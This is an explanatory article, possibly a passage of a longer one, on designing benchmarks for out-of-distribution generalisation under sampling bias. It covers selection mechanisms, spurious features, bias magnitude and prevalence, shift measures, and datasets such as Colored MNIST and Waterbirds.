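# Building and judging benchmarks for generalisation under realistic sampling bias

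## What sampling bias is and what a generalisation benchmark tests

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the data people collect and the population on which they will use a model, caused by how they selected the cases. Econometricians know it from surveys, where people decide whether to answer and those who do are not a random sample of the public. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, gives two examples from machine learning. A model that predicts the side effects of a treatment learns from the patients doctors chose to treat, and a model that predicts where an animal species lives learns mostly from regions that are easy to survey. Users of these models want predictions for all patients and all regions.

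A generalisation benchmark is a fixed collection of data with scoring rules that measures how accurate models remain on data unlike their training data. The field has no universally accepted terminology, according to *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), so the terms need defining first.

### Training data, test data and groups

Supervised learning starts from pairs of an input x (an image, a sentence, a patient's record) and a target y (the value to predict, such as a species or a diagnosis). The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training pairs come, and the test distribution is the one behind the test pairs. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a search for the model f with the smallest average error over the n training cases:

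(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the target. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that ERM can do well when the training and test distributions are the same but may fail severely when they differ. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new cases from the training distribution, usually a random part of the dataset that the experimenter held back. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases from a different distribution.

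Data often come in batches, each collected under its own conditions, such as at one hospital, in one region or under one setting of a selection rule. Each batch is called an environment, or domain. ERM pools the batches and ignores which one each case came from. OOD generalisation has a more demanding aim, which *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) defines as keeping the largest error over all environments small, even though the training data cover only some of them.

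The usual reason for failure is a spurious feature, one that predicts the target in the training data through an association that does not hold where people use the model. In the standard example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and a model that has learned the background fails on a cow in the desert. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that this can happen even when the other features are enough to classify every example correctly. They sorted handwritten digits into two classes, gave the classifier enough information about the digit's shape to separate the classes perfectly, and added a two-valued "background" variable that agreed with the class more often than not. They then reversed that agreement in the test data. The stronger the agreement had been in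 training, the lower the test accuracy.

Averages hide such failures, so many benchmarks report results by group. A group is the set of cases that share one combination of target and spurious feature, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted bird photographs onto backgrounds so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on the ID test but 60.0% in its worst group.

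That lower figure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst of them, whatever the proportions in deployment. This holds only if the kinds of cases within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test in which the mix of species within the smallest group of bird images changed, and most of the methods compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

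### Selection as a formula

Let S = 1 for a case that enters the dataset and S = 0 for one that does not. The collected data then follow P(x,y | S=1), and Bayes' rule connects this to the population:

P(x,y | S=1) = P(S=1 | x,y) · P(x,y) / P(S=1)

The denominator is the same for every case, so the collected distribution is proportional to P(S=1 | x,y) P(x,y). The factor P(S=1 | x,y) is the selection mechanism, which sets each case's chance of entering the sample. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use the same identity in reverse to recover the population from a biased sample. They have to assume that no case has a selection probability of zero, because reweighting can't recover a kind of patient who never enters the records.

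For prediction what matters is the relation between input and target, and dividing the formula through by the distribution of x gives

P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) · P(S=1 | x,y) / P(S=1 | x)

If selection depends only on the input, the last fraction equals one and the relation between input and label does not change. Only the distribution of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. A method that estimates P(y | x) directly, such as logistic regression, then approaches the right answer as data accumulate. Zadrozny checked this on census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. With more data, the bias did less harm to logistic regression, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent given the label, got worse.

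Sampling bias distorts test scores even when it does not affect what a model learns. Suppose a model is right for 95% of people under 30 and 75% of everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. Its true accuracy is 85%, but a test set with nine people under 30 for every older person gives 93%. Zadrozny concludes that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in training, which is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone building a benchmark.

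Selection that depends only on the target has a different effect. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy show a symptom. A study enrols every sick person but only one healthy person in ten. The symptom is still present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, but the probability that someone with the symptom is sick rises from 31% in the population (80 of 260) to 82% in the study (80 of 98). This is label shift, which Tasche (2026) defines in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* as a shift that leaves the distribution of inputs given the target unchanged. Because P(y | x) has changed, it is also a mild form of concept shift, a change in the relation between input and target. It is mild because the odds of disease rise tenfold for every value of the input, so anyone who knows how common the disease is in the population can undo the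 change.

When selection depends on both the features and the label, it can create an association between them that doesn't exist in the wider population. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts rating in the dataset, even if it doesn't among films in general. Statisticians call this collider bias. Two variables that both influence selection become dependent among the selected cases. Zadrozny writes that, in this situation, one cannot learn the mapping from features to labels unless the variables that drove the selection are also available for all cases.

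Selection can depend on the target even if nobody has looked at the target. In an example from *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021), the task is to predict cholesterol from blood pressure, but the data come from people who complained of chest pain, and the fitted model overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure. Similarly, a bank observes repayment only for the borrowers it approved. If the loan officer relied on an impression that predicts repayment but isn't in the file, selection depends on the target even after accounting for everything on record. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that such selection can look like a change in P(y | x), and that the data alone cannot confirm the usual assumption that recorded variables explain who was selected.

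Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the input x includes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) distinguishes random labels, where the same input can have different targets, from deterministic ones, where y = f(x). With deterministic labels, the input determines the target, so a rule that selects on both is equivalent to one that selects on the input alone, and the result is covariate shift. Computer simulations have deterministic labels, since each design gives one computed answer. Yuan and colleagues list sampling bias and covariate shift as separate problems, but in their simulated data the sampling bias is formally a type of covariate shift.

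The bias can still do harm if a model in effect uses only part of the input, such as the background of a photograph, because selection has changed the relation between that part and the target. Federici and colleagues note more generally that discarding part of the input can raise or lower concept shift, depending on which part is discarded. What follows therefore focuses on the relation between the spurious feature and the target, however the shift in the full input is classified.

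### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 cases, a binary feature and a binary label are independent, with 250 cases in each of the four combinations. A selection rule keeps 90% of the cases where the feature and label match and 10% of the cases where they do not.

| Feature | Label | Population | Selected | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
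| 0 | 1 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 225 | 25 |

The selected data contain 250 cases with each value of the feature and 250 with each label, the same balance as the population, so checking the two variables separately would not reveal the bias. The bias is entirely in the association between them. It is also not a label shift followed by a covariate shift, the combination that Tasche analyses, because the selection probabilities are not the product of one factor for the feature and another for the label. A label factor would have to favour label 1 by nine to one among cases with feature 1 and disfavour it by nine to one among the others.

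The rule "predict that the label equals the feature" is right for 450 of the 500 cases in an ID test, or 90%. On the population it is right for 500 of 1,000, the same as guessing. On the 500 cases that the selection left out, which form a sample with the bias reversed, it is right for only 50, or 10%.

To see why training would settle on this rule, suppose a second feature agrees with the label in 80% of cases in each of the four groups. Selection does not depend on this feature, so it predicts the label equally well everywhere.

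| Rule | ID test | Population | Bias reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first feature | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Follow the second feature | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

ERM selects the first rule, and a flexible model with access to both features does no better. When the two features disagree in the selected data, the label matches the first in 69% of cases, so the most accurate ID predictor always follows the first feature. More data from the same source would only add evidence for doing so. An ID test ranks the two rules in the wrong order for the population, while every other column of the table ranks them correctly.

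### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has four parts: training data, test data, a metric, and rules for choosing models. For an in-distribution (ID) benchmark, the training and test data are easy to produce by splitting a dataset at random. Yu and colleagues stress that the designer of an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark has to decide how to produce the shift between training and test data, by simulation or by dividing existing data, and whether a model could reasonably be expected to handle it. No model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training data.

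The choice of metric determines which failures are visible. Yu and colleagues observe that benchmarks with unbalanced groups mostly report performance on the worst group, while benchmarks built from several fairly balanced domains mostly report the average over all test cases. In the example above, a population average of 50% could come from a model that follows the first feature or from one that guesses at random. Accuracy by group distinguishes the two, because the first model scores 100% on some groups and 0% on others, while the second scores about 50% on every group.

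How a model is chosen can determine the result. Experimenters train several versions of a model and normally keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a batch of labelled cases separate from both the training and test data. Suppose the candidates are the two rules in the table. If the validation set has the same bias as the training data, the experimenter selects the first rule and reports 50% on the population. If it is drawn from the population instead, the experimenter selects the second rule and reports 80%, even though the training data, candidates and test are identical. Results from papers that use different kinds of validation set are therefore not comparable, but a benchmark that doesn't specify which kind to use encourages readers to compare them. A related concern is that a large model already trained on public data may have been trained on the test cases.

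### Two questions a benchmark may answer

An evaluator may want to know how well a model will do in a given deployment. Ulichney and Coston call this the target risk, the expected loss over the population on which people will use the model. To measure it, the evaluator needs test data that represent that population, or enough knowledge of how the data were selected to correct for the selection. In the worked example, if the model will serve the whole population, the relevant score for the first rule is 50%. Its 10% score on reversed data applies to a deployment that may not exist.

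A benchmark may instead test whether a model relies on a given spurious feature. For this purpose, realism matters less than changing the association between feature and target while keeping as much else as possible the same. The fall from 90% to 10% is strong evidence of reliance because the reversed sample is so extreme. A more direct method is to edit the feature. Veitch and colleagues describe changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes. They call a model counterfactually invariant if changing the irrelevant attribute never alters its prediction.

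The answers can differ. A model that ignores the spurious feature may still do badly in a new hospital because the scanners are different. Relying on the feature may work well if the selection that produced the training data also applies in deployment. Suppose a bank uses the model only on applicants who have passed the same screening as its past borrowers. If the screening works like the selection rule in the example, the first rule keeps its 90% there and the second its 80%, but the worse model would score higher on a benchmark with reversed bias.

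Veitch and colleagues prove a limited connection between the two questions. Under certain causal structures, if only the spurious association changes and the overall mix of labels stays the same, the invariant model with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant model in the new domain. A model that uses the feature may still do better there. The analyst must still judge, for each application, whether dependence on the feature is spurious.

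## Describing the bias the test should reproduce

Before building a test, a designer should describe the bias it is meant to reproduce by recording who or what selected the cases, which variables the selection depended on, how strongly it depended on them, and what share of the data it affected. All of this is known for the 1,000-case example, where the selection rule applied to every case and favoured matches between feature and label by nine to one.

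Real data rarely come with such a rule. Usually the designer has only a table of how often each feature value occurs with each label, and an association in that table can have several origins. It may come from selection or from the labelling. In COMPAS, a dataset of the risk scores that a commercial algorithm gave to people convicted of crimes, any link between race and risk level passes through the algorithm. The association may also exist in the population. For example, most people who wear heavy make-up are women, and a random sample of faces would show this too. Only an association created by selection is sampling bias. The record should therefore state how the data were gathered and, where possible, compare the association in the data with the one in the population. The measures of magnitude and prevalence described next use only the collected data, so they can't be used to distinguish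 these origins.

### Why earlier measures mislead

*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier measures of spurious association into three types. Let y be the target and a be one value of the spurious feature, such as a water background. The first measure is P(a | y), the share of a class that has the feature value. The second is P(y | a), the share of cases with that value that belong to the class. The third is the conditional entropy of the target given the feature, which is zero when the feature fully determines the target.

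The bias should be described by P(y | a), the probability of the target y given the spurious feature a, rather than by P(a | y). Models pick up spurious features because these are easier to learn than the real ones, so the description should capture how much a model can infer about the target from the spurious feature.

Both probabilities also ignore base rates. If 95% of the patients in a dataset are healthy and the choice of machine has nothing to do with disease, about 95% of those scanned on any machine will be healthy. P(y | a) is then 0.95, which looks like a severe bias.

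Entropy fails less obviously, because two opposite distributions can have the same entropy. Suppose 90% of all patients are healthy, but only 10% of those scanned on a portable machine are. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.33, so comparing entropies doesn't reveal that the proportions of healthy and sick patients are reversed.

Finally, a single number describes the whole feature well only if all its values are about equally predictive. Most artificial benchmarks are designed that way, but in the real datasets that Kuang and colleagues plotted, some values predict the target far better than others.

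### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues therefore score each feature value separately, by how far it moves the distribution of the target away from the overall one. This is the bias magnitude:

magnitude(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | a)) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / P(y | a)]

The sum runs over the values of y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The portable machine scores 1.76 nats, the nat being the unit when the logarithms are natural.

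Bias prevalence is the share of cases that carry a value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold θ:

prevalence(θ) = Σ P(a), over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ

In the 1,000-case example, each label makes up half of the selected data, and P(y=1 | a) is 0.9 for cases with the feature. The magnitude is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. By symmetry, cases without the feature have the same magnitude, so the prevalence is 1 at any threshold below 0.51.

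Suppose the feature occurs in only 5% of cases, again with P(y=1 | a) = 0.9 and P(y=1) = 0.5 overall. Its magnitude is still 0.51 nats, because the formula doesn't depend on how common the feature is. Of 1,000 cases, 50 have the feature, and 45 of those have label 1. That leaves 455 cases with label 1 among the other 950, or 47.9%. Because this is so close to one half, the magnitude of not having the feature is only 0.0009 nats. The prevalence is therefore 0.05 at any threshold between 0.0009 and 0.51 nats.

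This difference affects what a test can detect. Suppose, as before, that a second feature predicts the label with 80% accuracy everywhere. A model that follows the rare feature where it is present, and the second feature elsewhere, scores 80.5% on an ID test. If the rare feature's association with the label reverses, the model still scores 76.5%, whereas the same reversal took a model from 90% to 10% in the 1,000-case example. Yet the model is wrong about every case that has the rare feature and label 0. An ID test of 1,000 cases contains only five of these, so they barely affect the average.

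The order of the distributions in the formula matters, and swapping them changes the magnitude from 0.51 to 0.37. The magnitude is also infinite if some label never occurs together with a, which can happen by chance in a small dataset. Adding a small constant to every count before computing the proportions keeps the magnitude finite.

Prevalence also affects how to sort the cases. Researchers usually divide them into bias-aligned cases, where the feature and target follow the association, and bias-conflicting cases, where they don't. Kuang and colleagues add bias-neutral cases, where no feature value is above the threshold. In the 5% example, 950 of the 1,000 cases are neutral.

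### How far a few datasets can support a claim about real bias

Kuang and colleagues conclude that real biases are low in both magnitude and prevalence, and that existing benchmarks represent them badly. At a threshold of 0.1, they found a bias prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks.

Two datasets can show that low-prevalence bias exists and that the usual benchmarks leave it out, but not how common it is. The COCO figure covers only the association between men and skateboards, which earlier researchers had already singled out. A photograph without a skateboard is neutral in that respect, but it may show a kitchen, and kitchens may have their own association with gender. Prevalence for one attribute is therefore a poor guide to how many photographs carry any bias.

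The evidence from further datasets is also mixed. In the same paper's appendix, an income dataset and a German credit dataset do not resemble the benchmarks, but CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, does. In CelebA, heavy make-up is associated with women and its absence with men, so both values of the feature are informative.

The paper has a better argument in its theory, which shows what high prevalence requires. Take a feature and a label with two values each. The overall share of label 1 is an average over cases with and without the feature, so their departures from it must cancel:

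P(a) · [P(y=1 | a) − P(y=1)] = P(not a) · [P(y=1) − P(y=1 | not a)]

In the 5% example, this becomes 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.95 × 0.021, so a rare feature can have a strong bias only if its absence has almost none.

Both values of a feature can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the label it goes with. Let the strength of a bias be the rise in a label's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If 10% of cases have the label and both feature values must have a strength above 0.5, the bounds in Kuang and colleagues' proof imply that between 5% and 18% of cases have the feature. For a strength above 0.9, the range is 9% to 11%. Kuang and colleagues state that the two frequencies must match exactly, but their proof gives an exact match only in the limit where the feature determines the label.

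Matching the frequencies of the feature and its label isn't enough if both are low. In the table below, the strength stays at 0.8 while the feature and its label become rarer together. The first row is the 1,000-case example.

| Share of cases with the feature, and with its label | Magnitude of having the feature (nats) | Magnitude of not having it (nats) | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
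| 10% | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

High prevalence therefore requires a feature and a label that are fairly common and about equally frequent. Rare diseases, rare species and unusual objects don't meet that condition. Attributes such as gender often do, which may be why CelebA resembles the benchmarks. The frequencies of the feature and the label in the intended application are often known, and they limit how high the prevalence can be in a realistic test.

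### Three patterns of bias

Kuang and colleagues use their two measures, magnitude and prevalence, to define three patterns for building training data. The first, high magnitude with high prevalence, matches existing benchmarks. The second, high magnitude with low prevalence, follows COCO, and the third, low magnitude with low prevalence, follows COMPAS. Low magnitude with high prevalence can't occur, since only values above the threshold count towards prevalence. Kuang and colleagues also include unbiased data, a special case of the third pattern, because users of a debiasing method often don't know whether their data are biased.

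The paper applies the patterns to Colored MNIST, handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, by choosing how many of ten colours are tied to a digit and how often the tie holds. This choice can change which method performs better. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, beat ERM by 17 points on bias-conflicting digits under the first pattern but lost to it by 27 points under the second.

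The names of the patterns need care, however. The magnitudes below follow from the paper's construction if all ten digits and all ten colours are equally common.

| Pattern | Tied colours | P(digit given tied colour) | Magnitude of tied colours (nats) | Magnitude of other colours (nats) | Prevalence at 0.1 | Prevalence at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 10 | 0.98 | 3.20 | none left | 1 | 1 |
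| High magnitude, low prevalence | 1 | 0.98 | 3.20 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | none left | 1 | 0 |

At the threshold of 0.1 used for the COCO and COMPAS figures, all three patterns have a prevalence of 1. In the second pattern, this is because nearly all images of a digit have the one colour tied to it. The other nine colours almost never occur with that digit, and the KL formula gives a large value when a colour is nearly absent. The patterns' names fit only at thresholds above 0.37. Kuang and colleagues concede that the right threshold for the third pattern is unclear. A designer should compute the magnitudes from the finished dataset, report prevalence at several thresholds, and state the base of the logarithm.

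### Measuring the shift between training and test data

Magnitude and prevalence describe one dataset, but a benchmark's difficulty comes from how its training and test data differ. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides that difference into two parts. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as a drawing style absent from the training data. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different targets in each.

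Let z stand for the features that do not determine the target, with distribution p in training and q in the test. S is the set of values that occur in only one environment, and T the set that occur in both:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

The inner sum runs over the values of y. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that rarely occur in one of the environments.

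For the 1,000-case example, the integrals become sums over two feature values. Each value makes up half of both the selected data and the population, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is 0.4 between the selected data and the population, and 0.8 between the selected data and the cases with the bias reversed. If the feature occurs in 5% of cases and is uninformative in the test population, the correlation shift is 0.04. Low prevalence therefore makes the correlation shift small here, even though the magnitude for the affected cases is the same.

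These sums are possible only when the designer knows the feature. For images or text, Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts without naming it:

1. They train a neural network to tell which environment each case came from, given the input and its label, and draw all classes equally often.
2. They discard the network's final classifier and keep the part that extracts features. These are features whose relation to the label differs between environments, since others would not help with the task.
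3. They rescale the extracted features and estimate their density in each environment with kernel density estimation, which works like a smoothed histogram.
4. They draw random points from the density of the pooled features. A point where either environment's density falls below a small threshold counts towards diversity shift. A point where both densities exceed a threshold counts towards correlation shift, for which they also estimate a separate density for each class.

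Drawing the classes equally often removes label shift. A study that enrolled every sick person and one healthy person in ten would show no shift of either kind, so the designer has to record changes in class frequency separately.

In the published version, Ye and colleagues checked the estimates on Colored MNIST with two colours. They fixed the relation between colour and digit class at 0.1 in training and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the test. The estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0. If those settings are the share of cases in which colour and class match, the exact values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are in the right order but the nonzero ones are 10 to 20% too low. When every test digit was blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift 0. Two general-purpose distances between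 distributions, the earth mover's distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, barely changed as the correlation shift rose, so they are poor measures of this kind of bias.

Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured show almost entirely one kind of shift. Photographs from camera traps in new locations and tissue slides from new hospitals show diversity shift, while Colored MNIST and their version of CelebA show correlation shift. ImageNet-V2, a newly collected counterpart to the ImageNet photograph collection, has an appreciable correlation shift from the original, although a person can hardly see any difference. Designers therefore can't rely on inspecting examples to detect a shift. Ye and colleagues warn, though, that the size of a shift does not indicate how hard it is to generalise across it.

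### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

*NICO++*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, measures a different pair of quantities on a set of about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water or dim light. One is covariate shift, defined as the largest gap that any two models from a given class can show between how much they disagree on training inputs and how much they disagree on test inputs. If the class contains every possible model and each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, this equals half the total difference between the two input distributions.

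Concept shift compares two labelling rules, one for the training environment and one for the test environment. It is the share of cases on which the rules disagree, computed once on the training inputs and once on the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues report the smaller and the larger of these shares, because each one enters a bound on a model's error in the test environment:

test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + smaller concept shift

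test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error

The lower bound holds for every model, so no method can do well on a benchmark whose labelling rules conflict too much. Zhang and colleagues infer that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, and by that standard NICO++ is better than five older image datasets.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Smaller concept shift | Larger concept shift |
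|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| PACS | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DomainNet | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| VLCS | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Office-Home | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| MNIST-M | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Nobody knows the labelling rules, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each one with a model trained in that environment, which is the weak point of their method. PACS contains the same kinds of object in photographs, sketches and other styles. A sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same correct label, so the true concept shift should be close to zero, yet the estimates are 0.43 and 0.54. They seem to reflect mostly how badly a model trained on one style performs on another, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

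The recommendation also works against tests for spurious features. In the 1,000-case example, a model trained on the selected data predicts that the label equals the first feature, and a model trained on the reversed data predicts the opposite. The two models disagree on every case, so the estimated concept shift is 1 and the example would count as a very poor benchmark, even though the second feature gives 80% accuracy in both environments. Correlation shift is more informative for a benchmark built around selection.

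### Biases that occur together

One dataset can have several of these problems. In iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, some species appear far more often than others and the test images come from cameras absent from the training data. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested such combinations systematically. They used five image datasets with labelled attributes, such as the colour and size of an object. By choosing which images to train on, they created three kinds of shift: an attribute was spuriously correlated with the target, some attribute values were much rarer than others, or some values were missing from training. Applying these to different attributes gave 9 single and 24 combined shifts per dataset.

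Across 26 methods, combined shifts lowered accuracy more than single ones on average. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and it was harder than rare and missing values together. Adding either rare or missing values to a spurious correlation caused almost no further loss.

That last result may depend on how strong the correlation was. Jeon and colleagues left only 1% of counterexamples in the training data. With three equally common shapes, each tied to its own colour, that is a magnitude of about 2.4 nats and a prevalence of 1, well beyond the 1,000-case example. A model that already relies on colour almost completely has little accuracy left to lose. This design can't show whether a correlation with a magnitude of 0.1, or one that affects 5% of cases, would also outweigh the other shifts.

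The comparison of difficulty also rests mainly on two datasets, simple drawn shapes and CelebA, because the others had too few images to keep the training sets the same size. The test data gave every combination of attributes equal weight, but few real populations are that balanced. A designer who expects several biases should record the strength and prevalence of each separately. The designer should also build versions of the training data with each bias alone and with all of them together, because a strong correlation can hide the effect of everything else.

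## Choosing between artificial and naturally biased data

After describing a bias, a designer needs data that contain it and can get them in four ways. The designer can add an artificial feature to each input, such as a colour painted onto a handwritten digit, or assemble inputs from real parts, for example by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. A third option is to generate pictures from text descriptions with an image model. Finally, the designer can use real data, either as collected or after leaving out cases to create or strengthen an association.

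| | Added feature | Composite of real parts | Generated images | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the bias | Exact, at any strength | Exact for the parts combined | Exact for whatever the prompt names | None as collected; some after resampling |
| Knowledge of the right answer | Complete, including the best possible score | As good as the source labels | Depends on the generator following the prompt | As good as the labels; best possible score unknown |
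| Realism | Low | Real parts, odd combinations | Fairly high | High |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Low if object outlines exist | Computing time for generating and filtering | Collection, or cases lost in resampling |
| Annotation | None | Outlines of the objects | Spot checks | The spurious feature, for every case |
| Unintended cues | Few | Cut edges, mismatched light | Habits of the generator | Many, mostly unrecorded |

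### Colored MNIST

The added-feature approach is easiest to analyse in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made the original version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using two colours rather than the ten in Kuang and colleagues' version. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random to produce the noisy labels that the model has to predict. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the noisy label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% in the test environment.

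| Rule | Training, 90% environment | Training, 80% environment | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

As in the 1,000-case example, the best rule for the pooled training data always follows the more predictive feature. Here that is colour, which is right in 65% of the cases where it disagrees with shape (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% on new cases from the training environments, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test. Because the designers set the noise themselves, they know that this is close to the 75% maximum for a shape-based model, whereas no such maximum is known for a natural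 dataset.

The result depends on the flipped labels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version that leaves the labels clean and creates the bias by selection. Each digit gets a random colour, and in one training environment the experimenters keep the image with probability 0.9 if colour and label match and 0.1 if they don't. The match rates among the images they keep are again 90%, 80% and 10%. Given the same labels, painting and selecting produce the same distribution, so the two versions differ only in label noise. The table gives ERM's test error for each version.

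| Training images | Clean labels, colour bias by selection | Original design, a quarter of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 75% |
| 60,000 | 8% | 72% |

When the labels are clean, the shape fully determines the label, and ERM learns to use it despite the colour if given enough examples. Colour remains useful for predicting noisy labels, no matter how much data is collected. Which version is more realistic depends on the application. People agree on what most animal photographs show, but doctors can't be certain from an X-ray what a biopsy will find. A designer should match the label noise to the uncertainty of the real task, because the noise determines whether collecting more data would solve the problem.

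### Why the training environments must differ

Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that looks for features whose relation to the target is the same in every training environment. Shape meets that criterion because it matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments, but colour doesn't because it matches in 90% of cases in one and 80% in the other. IRM scored 66.9% in the test. If colour had matched the label in 90% of cases in both environments, it would also have met the criterion and looked like the better feature, and nothing in the data could have shown that it was spurious.

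*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) examines how much the environments need to differ. It adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST, using the usual relation between colour and label in one design and the opposite relation in the other. Below, +70% means the colour matches the label in 70% of cases, and −80% means it mismatches in 80%. The scores are accuracies on the −90% environment, which the models did not train on.

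| Method | Trained on +90%, +80%, +70% | Trained on +90%, +80%, −80% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| VREx (penalises unequal losses across environments) | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| GroupDRO (minimises the loss in the worst environment) | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| IRM | 43.8% | 51.7% |

A colour rule does reasonably well in the +90%, +80% and +70% environments, so a method that relies on finding an environment with high losses gets little signal from them. In the −80% environment, the same rule is wrong four times out of five.

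Part of the improvement, however, does not come from comparing environments. If the environments are equally large, the colour matches 80% of the pooled labels in the first design but only 63% in the second, which is less than the 75% for shape. Even ERM therefore gains less by relying on colour. The test is also easier because −90% closely resembles a training environment. To find out whether a method can detect a spurious feature, the designer should vary the bias between environments but keep the pooled association stronger than that of the reliable feature. Here, making the −80% environment a third the size of each of the others would raise the pooled match to 76%, just above the figure for shape.

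These scores are optimistic, since Salaudeen and Koyejo picked the models using labelled data from the test environment. When models were picked using validation data from the training environments, and only the original three environments were used, ERM, IRM and GroupDRO all scored 10.0%, the score the colour rule would give. Practical versions of IRM can also fail even when the strength of the colour relation varies between training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this with images reduced to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour.

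### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is closer to a real application than red and green digits are. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species with an outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. It lists oceans and natural lakes as the water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as the land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching type of background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two types of background.

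The 95% figure is P(a | y), the share of a class that has a given background. The training set has over three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so the background predicts the two classes unequally well. About 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, and 98% of birds on land are landbirds. These proportions give magnitudes of 0.96 nats for water and 0.44 for land. The prevalence is 1 at any threshold below 0.44, whereas many real biases affect only a small share of cases.

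The dataset has several known defects:

- Class imbalance and background bias coincide. Waterbirds on land are rare partly because waterbirds are rare. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, cite evidence that simply balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty of both Waterbirds and CelebA.
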